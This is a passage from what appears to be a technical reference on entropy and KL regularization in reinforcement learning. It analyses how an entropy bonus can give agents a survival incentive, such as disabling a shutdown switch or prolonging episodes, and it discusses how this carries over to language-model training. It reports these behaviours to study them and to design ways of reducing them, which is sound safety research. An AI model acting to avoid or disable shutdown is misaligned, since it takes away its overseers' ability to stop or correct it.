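*Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation* (Choe and Kim, 2025), the published version of the work on the wandering grid agent, compared several algorithms, including a version of SAC for discrete actions, on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. SAC did reasonably well only in StarPilot, Fruitbot and BigFish, where a longer game tends to bring a higher score. In BigFish it averaged 15.8 points on unseen levels, against 12.8 for PPO with an entropy cost. It did badly in games where the agent can carry on indefinitely without scoring, with 2.6 points against 6.5 in Leaper and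 1.4 against 4.2 in Plunder.

Choe and Kim attribute this pattern to reward inflation. Their account fits the explanation above for Hopper, Ant and Walker2D, where the bonus and the task also favor the same behavior. But SAC with discrete actions is unstable in other ways, and its scores varied so much during training that Choe and Kim reported its best average instead of its final one. Reward inflation is a plausible cause of the differences between games, but probably not the only reason for the poor overall result.

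### Tasks that never end

Yu and colleagues supported their claim about endless tasks with a small test on a version of SimpleChain in which node 4 was an ordinary node where the agent could stay. All three algorithms learned to spend 47 of the 50 steps there, the best possible result. SAC's value estimates still fluctuated, but it learned the task anyway.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason why the bonus need not matter in such tasks. The paper judges a policy by its average reward per step, including the regularizer. Over a long run, the agent collects that average at every step regardless of its next action. The same amount therefore cancels from the numerator and denominator of the formula for the soft-optimal policy, so only differences between actions affect the choice.

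The result assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy. A permanent shutdown state violates this assumption because the agent can never leave it. If the operators always switch a robot back on, it loses at most the entropy it would have collected while off. If they don't, the loss continues for the rest of the learner's time horizon, and the cancellation fails.

An entropy bonus can distort learning even when termination plays no part. Yu and colleagues tested four endless tasks in which a robot arm has to reach a point, or push, slide or lift an object to a target. SAC did much worse than SACLite at pushing and lifting. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the average bonus changes as SAC adjusts its temperature, so the value estimates have to keep changing too. The bonus may also make some states look better or worse than they are for the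 task.

SACZero, which removes only the changing average, helps tell these explanations apart. At pushing, it did about as well as SACLite, so the changing average was probably the main problem. At sliding and lifting, it did clearly worse than SACLite, which suggests the differences between states mattered too. SACLite was also much better than SAC on three of eight endless tasks from DeepMind's control suite and about equal on the other five. SACZero didn't improve on SAC on these tasks.

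The most safety-relevant of these comparisons used six navigation tasks in which the robot had to reach goals while breaking a constraint at most once in 2,000 steps. Episodes didn't end when the robot reached a goal or broke the constraint. In the pushing tasks, SAC exceeded the limit at the end of training, while SACLite and SACZero stayed within it. An entropy bonus can therefore interfere with a safety requirement even if it gives the agent no reason to avoid termination.

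### A separate discount for entropy

Shortening the horizon for entropy alone removes most of the survival incentive, because the incentive depends strongly on the horizon. Choe and Kim do this with a method they call entropy advantage policy optimization (EAPO). For each state, the learner predicts future task reward and future entropy separately. It uses each prediction to calculate how much better an action is than the policy's average, multiplies the entropy result by the temperature, and adds the two results. Because the predictions are separate, each can have its own discount factor.

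In the switch example, lowering the entropy discount to 0.9 while keeping the task-reward discount at 0.99 reduces the first term of the log-odds from 137.2 to about 12.5. With R = 2, the break-even temperature rises from 0.0146 to 0.16, so an engineer could use a temperature about eleven times higher before the agent became more likely than not to disable the switch.

In a preprint, Choe and Kim tried this on the grid task mentioned earlier. The agent has seven possible actions, four of which do nothing. It receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, and that reward falls steadily from near 1 at the start to 0.1 at the limit of 256 steps. The shortest route takes 10 steps. They trained each version with ten random seeds and measured its average path length.

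| Agent | Temperature 0.002 | Temperature 0.003 | Temperature 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy added directly to reward | 10.0 | 147.6 | 205.6 |
| EAPO, entropy discount 0.99 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 252.2 |
| EAPO, entropy discount 0.9 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 11.8 |

At a temperature of 0.004, the first agent collected about 1.84 units of entropy per step, close to the maximum of 1.95 (ln 7), so it was moving almost completely at random. The average of 148 steps at a temperature of 0.003 could come from a mix of runs that finished promptly and runs that never finished.

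By this reference's calculation, the agent should have finished at all three temperatures. With γ = 0.99, wandering forever is worth at most 192.6 times the temperature, or 0.77 at a temperature of 0.004. An agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps receives about 0.96, so the soft-optimal policy would not wander forever. But the reward for arriving drops below 0.77 after about 65 steps, and an agent that still acts at random will often take longer than that. Early in training, the agent may therefore have valued stepping onto the goal less than staying away, and it had little chance to learn that it could arrive sooner.

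The results at 0.003 support this explanation. The first agent and EAPO with an entropy discount of 0.99 had essentially the same objective, but only EAPO finished promptly. How the learner estimates future entropy can therefore determine whether the agent avoids termination. The break-even temperature is also not a safe upper limit, because a trained agent may start avoiding termination well below it.

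With an entropy discount of 0.9, wandering is worth at most 0.07 at the highest temperature. That is less than the smallest reward for reaching the goal, so even an agent that arrives at the last moment does better by finishing. This would explain why the third agent in the table needed fewer than 12 steps on average.

Choe and Kim tested the same change in four Procgen games, with five seeds each. Lowering the entropy discount from 0.99 to 0.9 led to much better scores in Dodgeball and Climber, where an agent can move around without gaining anything. Scores stayed about the same in BigFish and BossFight, which require long games anyway.

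These experiments also weaken the case for dropping the bonus altogether. With an entropy discount of 0.8, EAPO reached an average normalized score of 0.54 on unseen Procgen levels, against 0.42 for PPO with an entropy cost. In a grid task where the agent must find a key to open a door, EAPO succeeded with all ten seeds and PPO with three. The gain on four simulated robots was modest. Engineers who work with discrete actions may therefore have good reason to keep a bonus with a short horizon, which would leave some survival incentive, though a much smaller one.

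### Poor performance without longer episodes

An agent with an entropy bonus can do badly at its task for reasons other than avoiding termination. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which every run lasts exactly two steps. At the first step, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the range of actions earns a reward of 1 and the rest earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

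The best policy for task reward is to go to the good state and then act precisely, which lowers entropy. At a temperature of 1, the soft value is higher for going to the bad state (−0.304) than the good one (−0.603), because the agent loses 2 units of task reward in the bad state but gains 2.3 units of entropy by acting more randomly there. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this task, it learned to go to the bad state, while PPO without an entropy term learned to go to the good one.

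By this report's calculation, the two soft values would lead a soft-optimal agent to the bad state only 57% of the time, but SAC went there almost every time. Its policy is a single bell-shaped curve, which cannot easily cover both halves of the action range, so training settled on one half. A small advantage in soft value can therefore become a nearly certain choice when a network can represent only a limited set of policies.

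Zhang and colleagues also show that for any temperature, some reward for the bad state misleads the agent. Their main theorem extends this to any task with continuous actions. Adding suitable states can make the soft-optimal policy at a chosen state arbitrarily bad without changing the policy that is best for the task. Such cases therefore exist even after perfect training, but the theorem doesn't establish how common they are.

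They looked for the same problem in more realistic simulations. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor, and controlling a four-legged robot. At one point, when the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC's soft values favored an action that took the vehicle further away, where the policy's entropy was high, while value estimates without entropy favored steering back. On three other tasks, including Hopper, SAC did better than PPO, partly because entropy led it to try risky moves that earned more reward later.

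SAC and PPO differ in many ways, so comparing their scores alone doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. Zhang and colleagues therefore modified SAC to use value estimates without entropy wherever these differed strongly from the estimates with entropy. The modified agent corrected most of the errors in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks.

The two-step example is a useful control for the shutdown question because the agent gives up task reward for entropy but cannot prolong the run by doing so. Low scores alone therefore do not establish a survival incentive. An experimenter has to measure whether the agent delays an ending that the task rewards. The agent did so in the grid task, where its paths became longer, and in SimpleChain, where it failed to reach the terminal state.

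### Estimating the ratio

A rough estimate of the survival incentive is the temperature times the entropy per step times the horizon, where the horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) and γ is the discount factor. The designer then has to compare this estimate with the task reward that the agent would lose by continuing. The temperature and discount factor are usually set in the training code, although some algorithms change the temperature as they learn.

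Engineers rarely choose the discount factor with shutdown in mind. Adamczyk and colleagues note that they often pick a value that seems large enough, without knowing how far ahead the agent must look to do the task. In one swimming simulation, SAC performed poorly with the common default of 0.99 and succeeded only after careful tuning of the discount factor. If an engineer raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 to solve such a task, the survival incentive would become about ten times larger at the same temperature and entropy per step.

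The scale of the rewards is easy to misjudge because what matters is the difference in reward between stopping and continuing. A task can give thousands of points in total but very few for ending on time. Some training code also rescales rewards automatically, so the designer has to use the values the learner receives.

The entropy per step is the hardest of the four quantities to find. The number of actions gives only an upper limit, and with continuous actions the bonus can be negative. The estimate requires the entropy available after the agent has avoided termination, but training logs often report the policy's average entropy over the states the agent usually visits. In the switch example, an engineer using the logged average of 0.94 would estimate the entropy term at 93.1, when the true figure is 137.2. If the agent rarely avoided termination during training, the logs would contain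 almost no data about the states that follow.

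## Whether the effect disappears as the temperature is lowered

Premise 3 requires the survival incentive to still affect the agent's choices at the end of training, after any annealing of the temperature. In theory, annealing removes the incentive whenever accepting shutdown earns strictly more task reward than avoiding it, but not when both earn the same. In practice, the temperature may stay well above zero, and an agent can keep habits it learned while the bonus was large.

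### How quickly the lost task reward shrinks

A regularizer leads an agent to give up some task reward. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, begin with a well-known limit on this loss. Let J(π) be the expected discounted task reward of a policy, and D(π) its expected discounted KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy π* earns the most task reward, and π_α is the soft-optimal policy at temperature α. The proof takes two lines:

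J(π*) − αD(π*) ≤ J(π_α) − αD(π_α) ≤ J(π_α)

J(π*) − J(π_α) ≤ αD(π*)

The first inequality holds because no policy has a higher soft value than π_α, and the second because the divergence is never negative. Rearranging gives the second line. The loss is therefore at most a constant times the temperature.

The same argument works for an entropy bonus with discrete actions. The loss is at most α times the extra entropy that the soft-optimal policy collects over the whole run. In the switch example, the loss is at most about 137.2α. The table, calculated for this reference, compares this upper bound with the actual loss when accepting shutdown is worth 2.

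| Temperature | Log-odds of disabling | Expected task reward lost | Linear limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +37.2 | 2.00 | 2.74 |
| 0.014 | −5.6 | 0.007 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | −62.8 | about 10⁻²⁷ | 1.37 |

The linear limit is correct in every row, but it is far too pessimistic once the temperature drops below the break-even point. Müller and Cayci prove a much sharper result. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is at most

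(1/α)^c × exp(−Δ/α)

The exponent Δ is the smallest advantage gap, meaning the least value an agent can lose by taking one suboptimal action and acting optimally afterwards. The number c is the discounted divergence between the reference policy and the policy the agent approaches as the temperature falls. Müller and Cayci also prove a lower bound with the same Δ, so the loss can't shrink at a faster exponential rate. The loss never reaches zero at a positive temperature unless every action is optimal.

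Because of the power of 1/α, the temperature may have to fall a long way before lowering it helps. If a task requires one particular action out of four at every step, the reference policy is uniform, and γ is 0.99, then c is 138.6. With a gap of 2, the exponential term outweighs the power of 1/α only below a temperature of about 0.0024, by this reference's calculation. The formula is an upper limit, so the actual loss may become small at a much higher temperature.

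The rate is exponential because lowering the temperature has the same effect as training for longer without a regularizer. Müller and Cayci treat 1/α as time. The policy starts at the reference policy, where the temperature is infinite, and follows the path of an idealized version of natural policy gradient, a common training method. Along this path, the probability of each action changes at a rate equal to its current probability times its current advantage (how much better it is than the policy's average). The probability of an action with a constant advantage of −2 would shrink in proportion to exp(−2/α).

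The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a KL penalty as the regularizer, with a reference policy that gives every action some probability. It also requires that any policy giving every action some probability has a chance of reaching every state. The result describes the exact soft-optimal policy at each temperature, which a neural network only approximates.

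A KL penalty with a terminal state fits these conditions, because one can replace the terminal state with an absorbing state in which the agent copies the reference policy for free. An entropy bonus that stops at termination doesn't fit directly, because it also pays a constant amount for every step before termination. In the switch example, however, the effect of that constant is easy to calculate. Well below the break-even temperature, the probability of disabling the switch is approximately

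e^137.2 × exp(−R/α)

With a KL penalty to the uniform policy, the first factor is absent and the probability is approximately exp(−R/α). The survival incentive therefore multiplies the probability by an enormous constant but doesn't change the exponent. If R is positive, a low enough temperature overcomes any constant, and the agent accepts shutdown almost every time. The temperature has to be R/137.2 or less, so training has to anneal very thoroughly when the advantage of shutdown is small. If R is 0.001, the temperature has to drop below about 0.000007.

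These bounds concern lost task reward, which is a poor measure of whether an agent accepts shutdown. An agent that always disables the switch when R is 0.001 loses only 0.001. An engineer who stops annealing once the score no longer improves could easily miss a difference that small, because scores normally vary by more than that between training runs. Whether the agent accepts shutdown therefore depends on the gap at the shutdown decision, whereas Δ is the smallest gap anywhere in the task.

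With continuous actions, even the linear limit can fail. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues describe an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of 1 only if it picks exactly ½. A policy that always picks ½ has infinite divergence from the uniform policy, so αD(π*) is infinite at every positive temperature, and the regularized agent never earns the reward. This case is extreme because real controls have some tolerance. If accepting shutdown required setting a dial within a band covering 1% of its range, the narrowness of the band would add only ln 99, or about 4.6, to the log-odds of disabling the switch.

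### Ties on task reward

When several policies earn the most task reward, the agent still favors one of them as the temperature is lowered. Müller and Cayci show that a KL penalty leads to the reward-optimal policy closest to the reference policy, with distance measured over the whole discounted run. With an entropy bonus, the agent approaches the reward-optimal policy that collects the most entropy over the run.

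This follows from the inequality behind the linear limit. At any positive temperature, a soft-optimal policy earns no more task reward than a reward-optimal one but has at least as high a soft value, so it must collect at least as much entropy as every reward-optimal policy. Because this holds at each positive temperature, it also holds in the limit. As the temperature falls, the regularizer becomes negligible compared with differences in task reward, but when policies tie on task reward, the regularizer alone determines which one is optimal.

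In the switch example with R = 0, neither option earns any task reward, so the log-odds of disabling the switch are 137.2 − 0/α, which is 137.2 at every positive temperature α. The agent accepts shutdown less than once in 10⁵⁹ choices, whether α is 1 or one millionth. At a temperature of exactly zero, the agent would have no preference, so training at temperatures approaching zero doesn't produce the same choice as training at zero.

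Under a KL penalty to the uniform policy, the agent in the same tie disables the switch half the time at every temperature, because continuing incurs no penalty as long as it can choose uniformly among its actions. If the task required one particular action at every later step and the total reward were still zero, the agent would almost always accept shutdown, again at any temperature.

Removing the regularizer doesn't necessarily change how ties between reward-optimal policies are broken. The low-temperature policies follow the same path as unregularized natural policy gradient, so an idealized learner using that method also ends at the reward-optimal policy closest to its starting policy. An agent that already tends to disable the switch before such training could therefore keep that tendency if disabling the switch doesn't affect the new task reward.

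Exact ties between unrelated rewards are rare, but they matter because some proposed shutdown designs deliberately create them by compensating the agent for stopping. A tie also occurs in any task where the agent has already earned all the reward it can and loses nothing by waiting.

A trained network may not settle a tie as the theory predicts, because its value estimates contain errors. At a temperature α of 0.0001, the entropy bonus makes disabling the switch worth only 0.0137 more than accepting shutdown. If the network underestimated the value of disabling the switch by 0.05, the log-odds of disabling it would change from +137 to about −363, by this reference's own calculation. Overestimating that value would make the agent even more likely to disable the switch. At very low temperatures, small errors can therefore make either choice almost certain. The theory is reliable for ties only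 if the errors are well below 137.2α.

Jhaveri and colleagues saw a mild version of this without any neural network. They used a small problem whose optimal policies earn the same average reward but differ in how much the reward varies, and lowered the temperature in steps from 0.1 to one billionth. They did this once with 64-bit numbers and once with less precise 32-bit numbers. Ordinary annealing approached an optimal policy both times, but the resulting distributions of rewards were different, so numerical precision alone had affected which optimal policy it approached.

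### Different temperatures for values and actions

Jhaveri and colleagues propose a remedy they call the "temperature decoupling gambit". The learner calculates soft values at one temperature, and the agent chooses its actions at a higher one. Both temperatures approach zero, but the value temperature has to fall faster, so that its ratio to the action temperature also approaches zero. For example, if the action temperature is τ, the value temperature can be τ².

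With a single temperature τ, the regularizer's effect on the log-odds in a tie stays constant as τ falls. If the values are computed at temperature τ² instead, the regularizer changes them by an amount proportional to τ². The policy still divides differences in value by τ, so the effect on the log-odds is proportional to τ and disappears as τ falls.

Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the resulting policy approaches the reference policy restricted to optimal actions. With a uniform reference policy, the agent is equally likely to choose any of the actions that are best for the task in its current state. The proof requires the reference policy to give the best actions at least some minimum probability in every state, which a uniform policy over a finite set of actions always does.

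Jhaveri and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a problem with three states and two actions. The regularizer was a KL penalty to the uniform policy, γ was 0.9, and the agent learned with soft Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates soft values from experience. In one state, both actions were equally good for the task. As the temperature fell, the ordinary agent settled on one of them, while the agent with separate temperatures kept choosing evenly between them. The two agents behaved alike in the other states. In their account, the ordinary agent gave up one of the optimal actions so that it could act more evenly on average over the long run.

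This result also shows that a KL penalty to the uniform policy doesn't always make an agent choose equally rewarding actions equally often. In an invented example, two actions are equally rewarding, but the first leads to a future where both actions are always equally good, and the second leads to a future where only one action is any good. With γ = 0.9, the KL penalties in the second future add up to 6.2 times the temperature. By this reference's own calculation, the agent would pick the first action 99.8% of the time at any temperature.

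In the switch example with R = 0, the method makes disabling the switch worth 137.2τ². The agent divides this by τ when it chooses, so the log-odds of disabling the switch are 137.2τ. The table, also calculated for this reference, shows how the probability of disabling the switch changes with τ.

| Action temperature τ | Entropy bonus, one temperature | Entropy bonus, values at τ² | KL penalty, uniform reference |
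|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 53% | 50% |

The method also helps when the agent is rewarded for accepting shutdown. With R = 2, the log-odds of resisting are 137.2τ − 2/τ, so the agent is more likely to accept shutdown when the action temperature is below about 0.12. At that point the value temperature is 0.0146, the same break-even temperature as before. The value temperature alone determines which option is more likely, and the action temperature determines how often the agent picks the other. An engineer could therefore keep the randomness needed for exploration while making the survival incentive small. An entropy cost is close to the extreme case, where the policy stays random but the values contain no entropy.

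However, Jhaveri and colleagues have no formula for how low the temperatures must be to get within a given distance of the final policy. Their method also makes the agent indifferent in a tie, but doesn't make it accept shutdown. At an action temperature of 0.001, the agent in the table still disables the switch about half the time. A designer who wants the agent to shut down reliably has to give shutdown a positive reward.

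### Automatic temperature tuning

The theoretical results assume that the temperature approaches zero, but a widely used tuning rule for SAC doesn't require this. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the engineer chooses a target entropy, and during training the algorithm lowers the temperature when the policy's average entropy is above the target and raises it when the average is below. The official SAC code starts the temperature at 1.0, and it typically falls as the policy becomes more precise.

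*Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) still uses the rule. It tunes the temperature automatically because the scale of the value estimates often changes as the policy improves, which can make a fixed temperature unsuitable. A diffusion policy produces actions by gradually refining random noise, and its entropy is too hard to calculate exactly, so the method compares a lower bound on the entropy with the target.

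Under this rule, the temperature approaches zero only if the policy can reach the target entropy without a bonus. Most tasks with continuous actions have a best action, and a policy that always took it would have an entropy of minus infinity. The temperature has to stay positive to prevent this. For example, suppose that missing the best setting of a dial by a distance x reduces the value by x², and that the target entropy is −1. By this reference's own calculation, the temperature settles at about 0.016. If the designer multiplied all rewards by ten, it would settle at about 0.16, so rescaling the rewards wouldn't make the bonus less important.

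A target of −1 penalizes the average step, but it may not turn the survival incentive into a reason to stop in every state. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives minus one per action dimension as the common default. The rule applies one temperature to every state and controls only the average entropy, so a state in which the agent's actions have no consequences can still have an entropy well above the target.

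Suppose the agent in the last example can disable a switch and enter such a state, where it can set the dial anywhere from −1 to 1. A uniform choice has an entropy of ln 2, so staying there is worth 68.6α with γ = 0.99, or about 1.1 at the temperature of 0.016. The agent would be more likely to disable the switch than to accept a shutdown reward of less than 1.1, even after the temperature had settled. This calculation assumes that the agent rarely visited the state in training. If it spent much time there, the average entropy would rise and the rule would lower the temperature.

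In *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize the fixed target for a different reason. They point out that an engineer must gradually reduce the temperature to zero to recover the original task objective, and they argue that a fixed target doesn't do this. They also argue that it can be too low for exploration early in training and too high for precise control later. Automatic tuning therefore doesn't guarantee that premise 3 is false, although it may leave the temperature low enough in a particular task.

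SAC has to relearn its value estimates whenever the temperature changes, a problem that Yu and colleagues had noticed and that Zhan and colleagues address. Just after the temperature falls, the estimates still contain the larger bonuses from before. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by training two networks, one to predict future task reward and one to predict future entropy, with the temperature left out of both. This separation resembles the one in Choe and Kim's method. The policy multiplies the entropy prediction by the current temperature, so lowering the temperature immediately reduces the weight of future entropy in the agent's choices.

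The DSAC-E algorithm scored 12,542 on a simulated humanoid, against 10,829 for the algorithm it extends. It still rewards future entropy, so predicting that entropy in a separate network doesn't remove the survival incentive. But the separate network makes the incentive easier to inspect, because an engineer can read from it how much entropy the learner predicts after each action.

### The robot that did the splits

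Yu and colleagues observed an agent whose behaviour persisted after most of its entropy bonus was gone. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot earns up to 300 points for walking to the far end of a course. If it falls, the episode ends and it loses 100 points. An episode can last up to 1,600 steps. Yu and colleagues trained SAC, SACLite and SACZero on this task for 5 million steps, starting at a temperature of 1.

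SAC was still performing poorly after 2 million steps. In one type of failure, the robot did the splits on the ground and stayed there instead of moving forward, which kept it from falling and made the episode longer. This behaviour had started just after 1 million steps, when most episodes were reaching the time limit and the robot still received a positive entropy bonus for each step.

The bonus had largely decayed by about 1.2 million steps because the temperature had fallen, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million steps. Yu and colleagues report that SAC took quite some time to recover. SACLite and SACZero quickly abandoned the same behaviour.

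The task's penalty for falling also encouraged the robot to do the splits. A robot that can't yet walk loses 100 points if it tries and falls, but nothing if it stays still. This probably explains why the behaviour also appeared in SACLite, which receives no entropy bonus. The comparison suggests that the bonus strengthened or prolonged a habit that the task reward had already encouraged.

At the start of training, the bonus was large enough to do this. The robot has four motors that take commands between −1 and 1, so its maximum entropy is 4 ln 2, or about 2.8 per step. The 300 points for finishing the course average only 0.19 per step over 1,600 steps. By this reference's calculation, which assumes that the training code didn't rescale the rewards, the initial bonus could be almost fifteen times as large as the reward for walking. Its discounted total over future steps could reach 277 points,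 compared with the 100-point penalty for falling.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a habit might persist after the bonus has gone because the agent explores very little once the temperature is very low. It may then be stuck with a policy that is better than similar ones, even if a very different policy would do better. They warn that the damage to training may be irreversible by then. SAC's memory of past experience may also have slowed its recovery. The memory could hold 3.2 million steps, so after 2 million steps the agent was still learning from everything it had done, including the time it spent doing the splits.

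This is the most direct evidence for premise 3 in a trained agent, but it comes from examining one intermediate policy on a single task. The robot also partly recovered, whereas premise 3 requires the effect to last until training ends. SAC still scored much lower than SACZero at the end of the 5 million steps. Yu and colleagues attribute this to reward inflation, but they don't report whether the robot was still doing the splits at that point.

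### Schedules and path dependence

Mathematical results on annealing generally show that lowering the temperature on a suitable schedule leads to the best policy for the original task. Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024), in *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space*, study problems that end when a system leaves a given region, so termination is part of the model. At a fixed temperature, their method approaches the best policy for the objective that includes the entropy bonus, and does so exponentially fast. If the temperature falls at a suitable rate, the method approaches the best policy for the original task instead. After a training time S, the remaining error is proportional to 1/S for discrete actions, and to 1/√S for more general actions under additional conditions.

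*Randomized Optimal Switching Problem and Related Mirror Descent Flow* (2026) extends this kind of result to problems where a controller decides when to switch between modes of operation. The error again comes partly from incomplete training and partly from the regularizer. Lowering the temperature reduces the regularizer's part but also tends to slow training. Müller and Cayci calculate this trade-off for natural policy gradient with finitely many states and actions. If the temperature is chosen optimally for the number of training steps k, the total error shrinks exponentially in √k.

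These results assume that the learner calculates each update exactly. The switching paper names robustness to noisy estimates as a remaining challenge. Noise matters particularly for shutdown because an agent learns about an option by trying it. In the switch example with R = 2 and a temperature of 0.02, the soft-optimal agent accepts shutdown about 7 times in 10¹⁷ choices. An agent that wrongly estimated the reward for accepting at 1 would accept even more rarely, so in practice it would never try the option and discover the error. If the temperature then fell to 0.01, this agent would still almost always disable the switch, whereas an agent with accurate values would start accepting shutdown.

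Some recent methods limit how fast the temperature may fall. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) describes a learner that starts at a high temperature and lowers it in stages, starting each stage from the result of the previous one. The learner is guaranteed to approach the correct solution only if that solution changes little enough between neighbouring stages. Otherwise, it may start a stage outside the region where the guarantee applies.

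Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, derive a schedule for lowering the temperature from the physics of systems that change too quickly to remain in equilibrium. An agent needs time to adapt to each new temperature, and the total work of adapting depends on the path the temperature takes as well as its start and end points. The schedule lowers the temperature slowly while the agent's rewards vary a lot and faster once they vary less.

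In tests on a simulated humanoid, SAC's automatic rule lowered the temperature quickly at first, which made the policy almost deterministic, and later raised it again. The new schedule, which only lowered the temperature, led to better performance, and the path the temperature followed was more consistent across runs.

A temperature that rises again matters for shutdown because it could fall below the break-even point and then return above it. In the switch example, if the temperature rose from 0.01 to 0.02, a soft-optimal agent would go from almost always accepting shutdown to almost always disabling the switch. A shutdown test halfway through training would then give a misleading result. However, Adamczyk and colleagues measured performance on a walking task without a shutdown choice. The path dependence in their theory is a penalty incurred during learning, and it doesn't establish that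 different schedules leave the agent with different final policies.

Yan and colleagues replace the fixed entropy target with a minimum level of randomness that falls as the agent's score approaches the best possible score. With continuous actions, the minimum spread of the policy is proportional to the remaining distance from that score. With discrete actions, the method limits how far apart the probabilities can be. The minimum restricts the policy without adding to the reward, so it gives the agent no reason to prolong an episode. It would also keep an agent trying the shutdown option while its score is still low, giving it a chance to correct a wrong estimate. With two actions and the recommended setting, the less likely action keeps a probability of at least about one in 3.3 million even at the best possible score. An agent that had learned to accept shutdown could therefore still disable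 the switch on rare occasions.

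## Entropy and KL terms in the training of language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated robots and small games, but worries about shutdown now centre on large language models, which increasingly carry out long tasks with software tools. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, often with a KL penalty and sometimes with an entropy term. Most of the published recipes described below don't satisfy premise 1, because they leave entropy out or don't count it in future value. But if a developer added an entropy bonus to the reward at every token, it could easily be large enough to satisfy premise 2.

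### A response as an episode

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an episodic task. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action is a choice of the next token from a vocabulary of about 150,000. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and when the model picks it, the response and the episode end.

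The task reward usually arrives only at the end of the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is a score from a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. For maths and code, a program can check the answer instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually apply the RLHF score at the end but spread the KL penalty across the tokens. The switch example has the same structure, with a reward for stopping and a regularizer at every step until then.

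The horizon is much longer, though. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) always uses a discount factor of 1 for this kind of training, so a token 10,000 steps away counts as much as the next one. Only the maximum response length limits the total. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek raised that limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens while training one model.

### Adding up the terms

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the regularizer has a weight of 0.001. (This weight is the temperature α, which is separate from the sampling temperature that developers set when they generate text.) Suppose also that the model's entropy is 0.2 per token and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.05 per token. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) mentions 0.2 as an example of a minimum entropy that an earlier recipe enforced. The KL figure is invented. The table,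 calculated for this reference, gives the regularizer's contribution to the value of a response.

| Regularizer | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the reward, summed | +0.2 | +2.0 | +13.1 |
| Entropy in the reward, averaged | +0.0002 | +0.0002 | +0.0002 |
| KL penalty in the reward, summed | −0.05 | −0.5 | −3.3 |

With a summed entropy bonus, a model earns as much reward from 5,000 extra tokens as from a correct answer. If it chose tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 150,000, each choice would have an entropy of 11.9 nats, and about 84 tokens would earn the same reward.

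*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) addresses this problem. It puts entropy in the reward and notes that a model can trivially increase the total "by producing longer responses". Dividing the total by the length of the response fixes this, as in the second row of the table. Padding a response with random tokens would still raise the average, but with a weight of 0.001 the entropy term cannot exceed 0.012.

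A summed KL penalty works in the opposite direction. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that it may implicitly penalize long responses and keep them from growing during training. A model that copied the reference model would avoid the penalty, but one that differed in when it stopped would incur it. Suppose the reference model would end the response at some point with a probability of one in a million. A model that always stopped there would incur a single penalty of 13.8 times the KL weight. By this report's calculation, the penalty therefore favors stopping there only if doing so saves more than about 276 tokens at the rate in the table.

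### Terms in the reward and terms in the loss

These totals matter only if training counts them when it judges the decision to continue. Let k₁, k₂ and so on be the KL charges at successive tokens, with T the last one. If the charges are part of the reward, training judges the choice of token t by everything that follows from it:

kₜ + kₜ₊₁ + … + k_T

Many recipes instead put the KL penalties in the loss, the quantity that each training update reduces directly. The update then changes the probabilities at token t to reduce only kₜ. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that this gives only part of the correct gradient because it ignores the current token's effect on later penalties. They found this method in several open-source projects. The difference between the two placements of the penalties is the same as that between an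 entropy bonus and an entropy cost.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, puts the KL term in the loss. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a network to estimate future value. The rewards it compares don't include the KL penalties, so a long response doesn't score lower for accumulating more of them.

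Tang and Munos show that the simplest KL estimate has no effect on average when it is added to the loss, because its expected gradient is zero. GRPO's estimate does pull the model toward the reference model, but it penalizes the KL divergence with the two policies swapped.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested these choices by training two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on maths problems. The simplest estimate was unstable in the loss, while GRPO's estimate was stable in the loss but made training collapse in the reward. Using the simplest estimate in the reward gives the correct gradient, and it led to better results on maths and on questions from other subjects. A developer who follows this finding will penalise the model for later tokens, which gives it a reason to finish sooner.

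For entropy, the same correction would have the opposite effect on length. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) splits the gradient of a response's total entropy into two parts. The first changes how random the current choice is, and the second changes which states the model is likely to reach later. Its analysis keeps only the first part. Only the second can create a survival incentive, because continuing the response lets the model reach more states with entropy. If a developer restored the second part to make the gradient correct, the entropy penalty would become an entropy bonus.

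### What published recipes do

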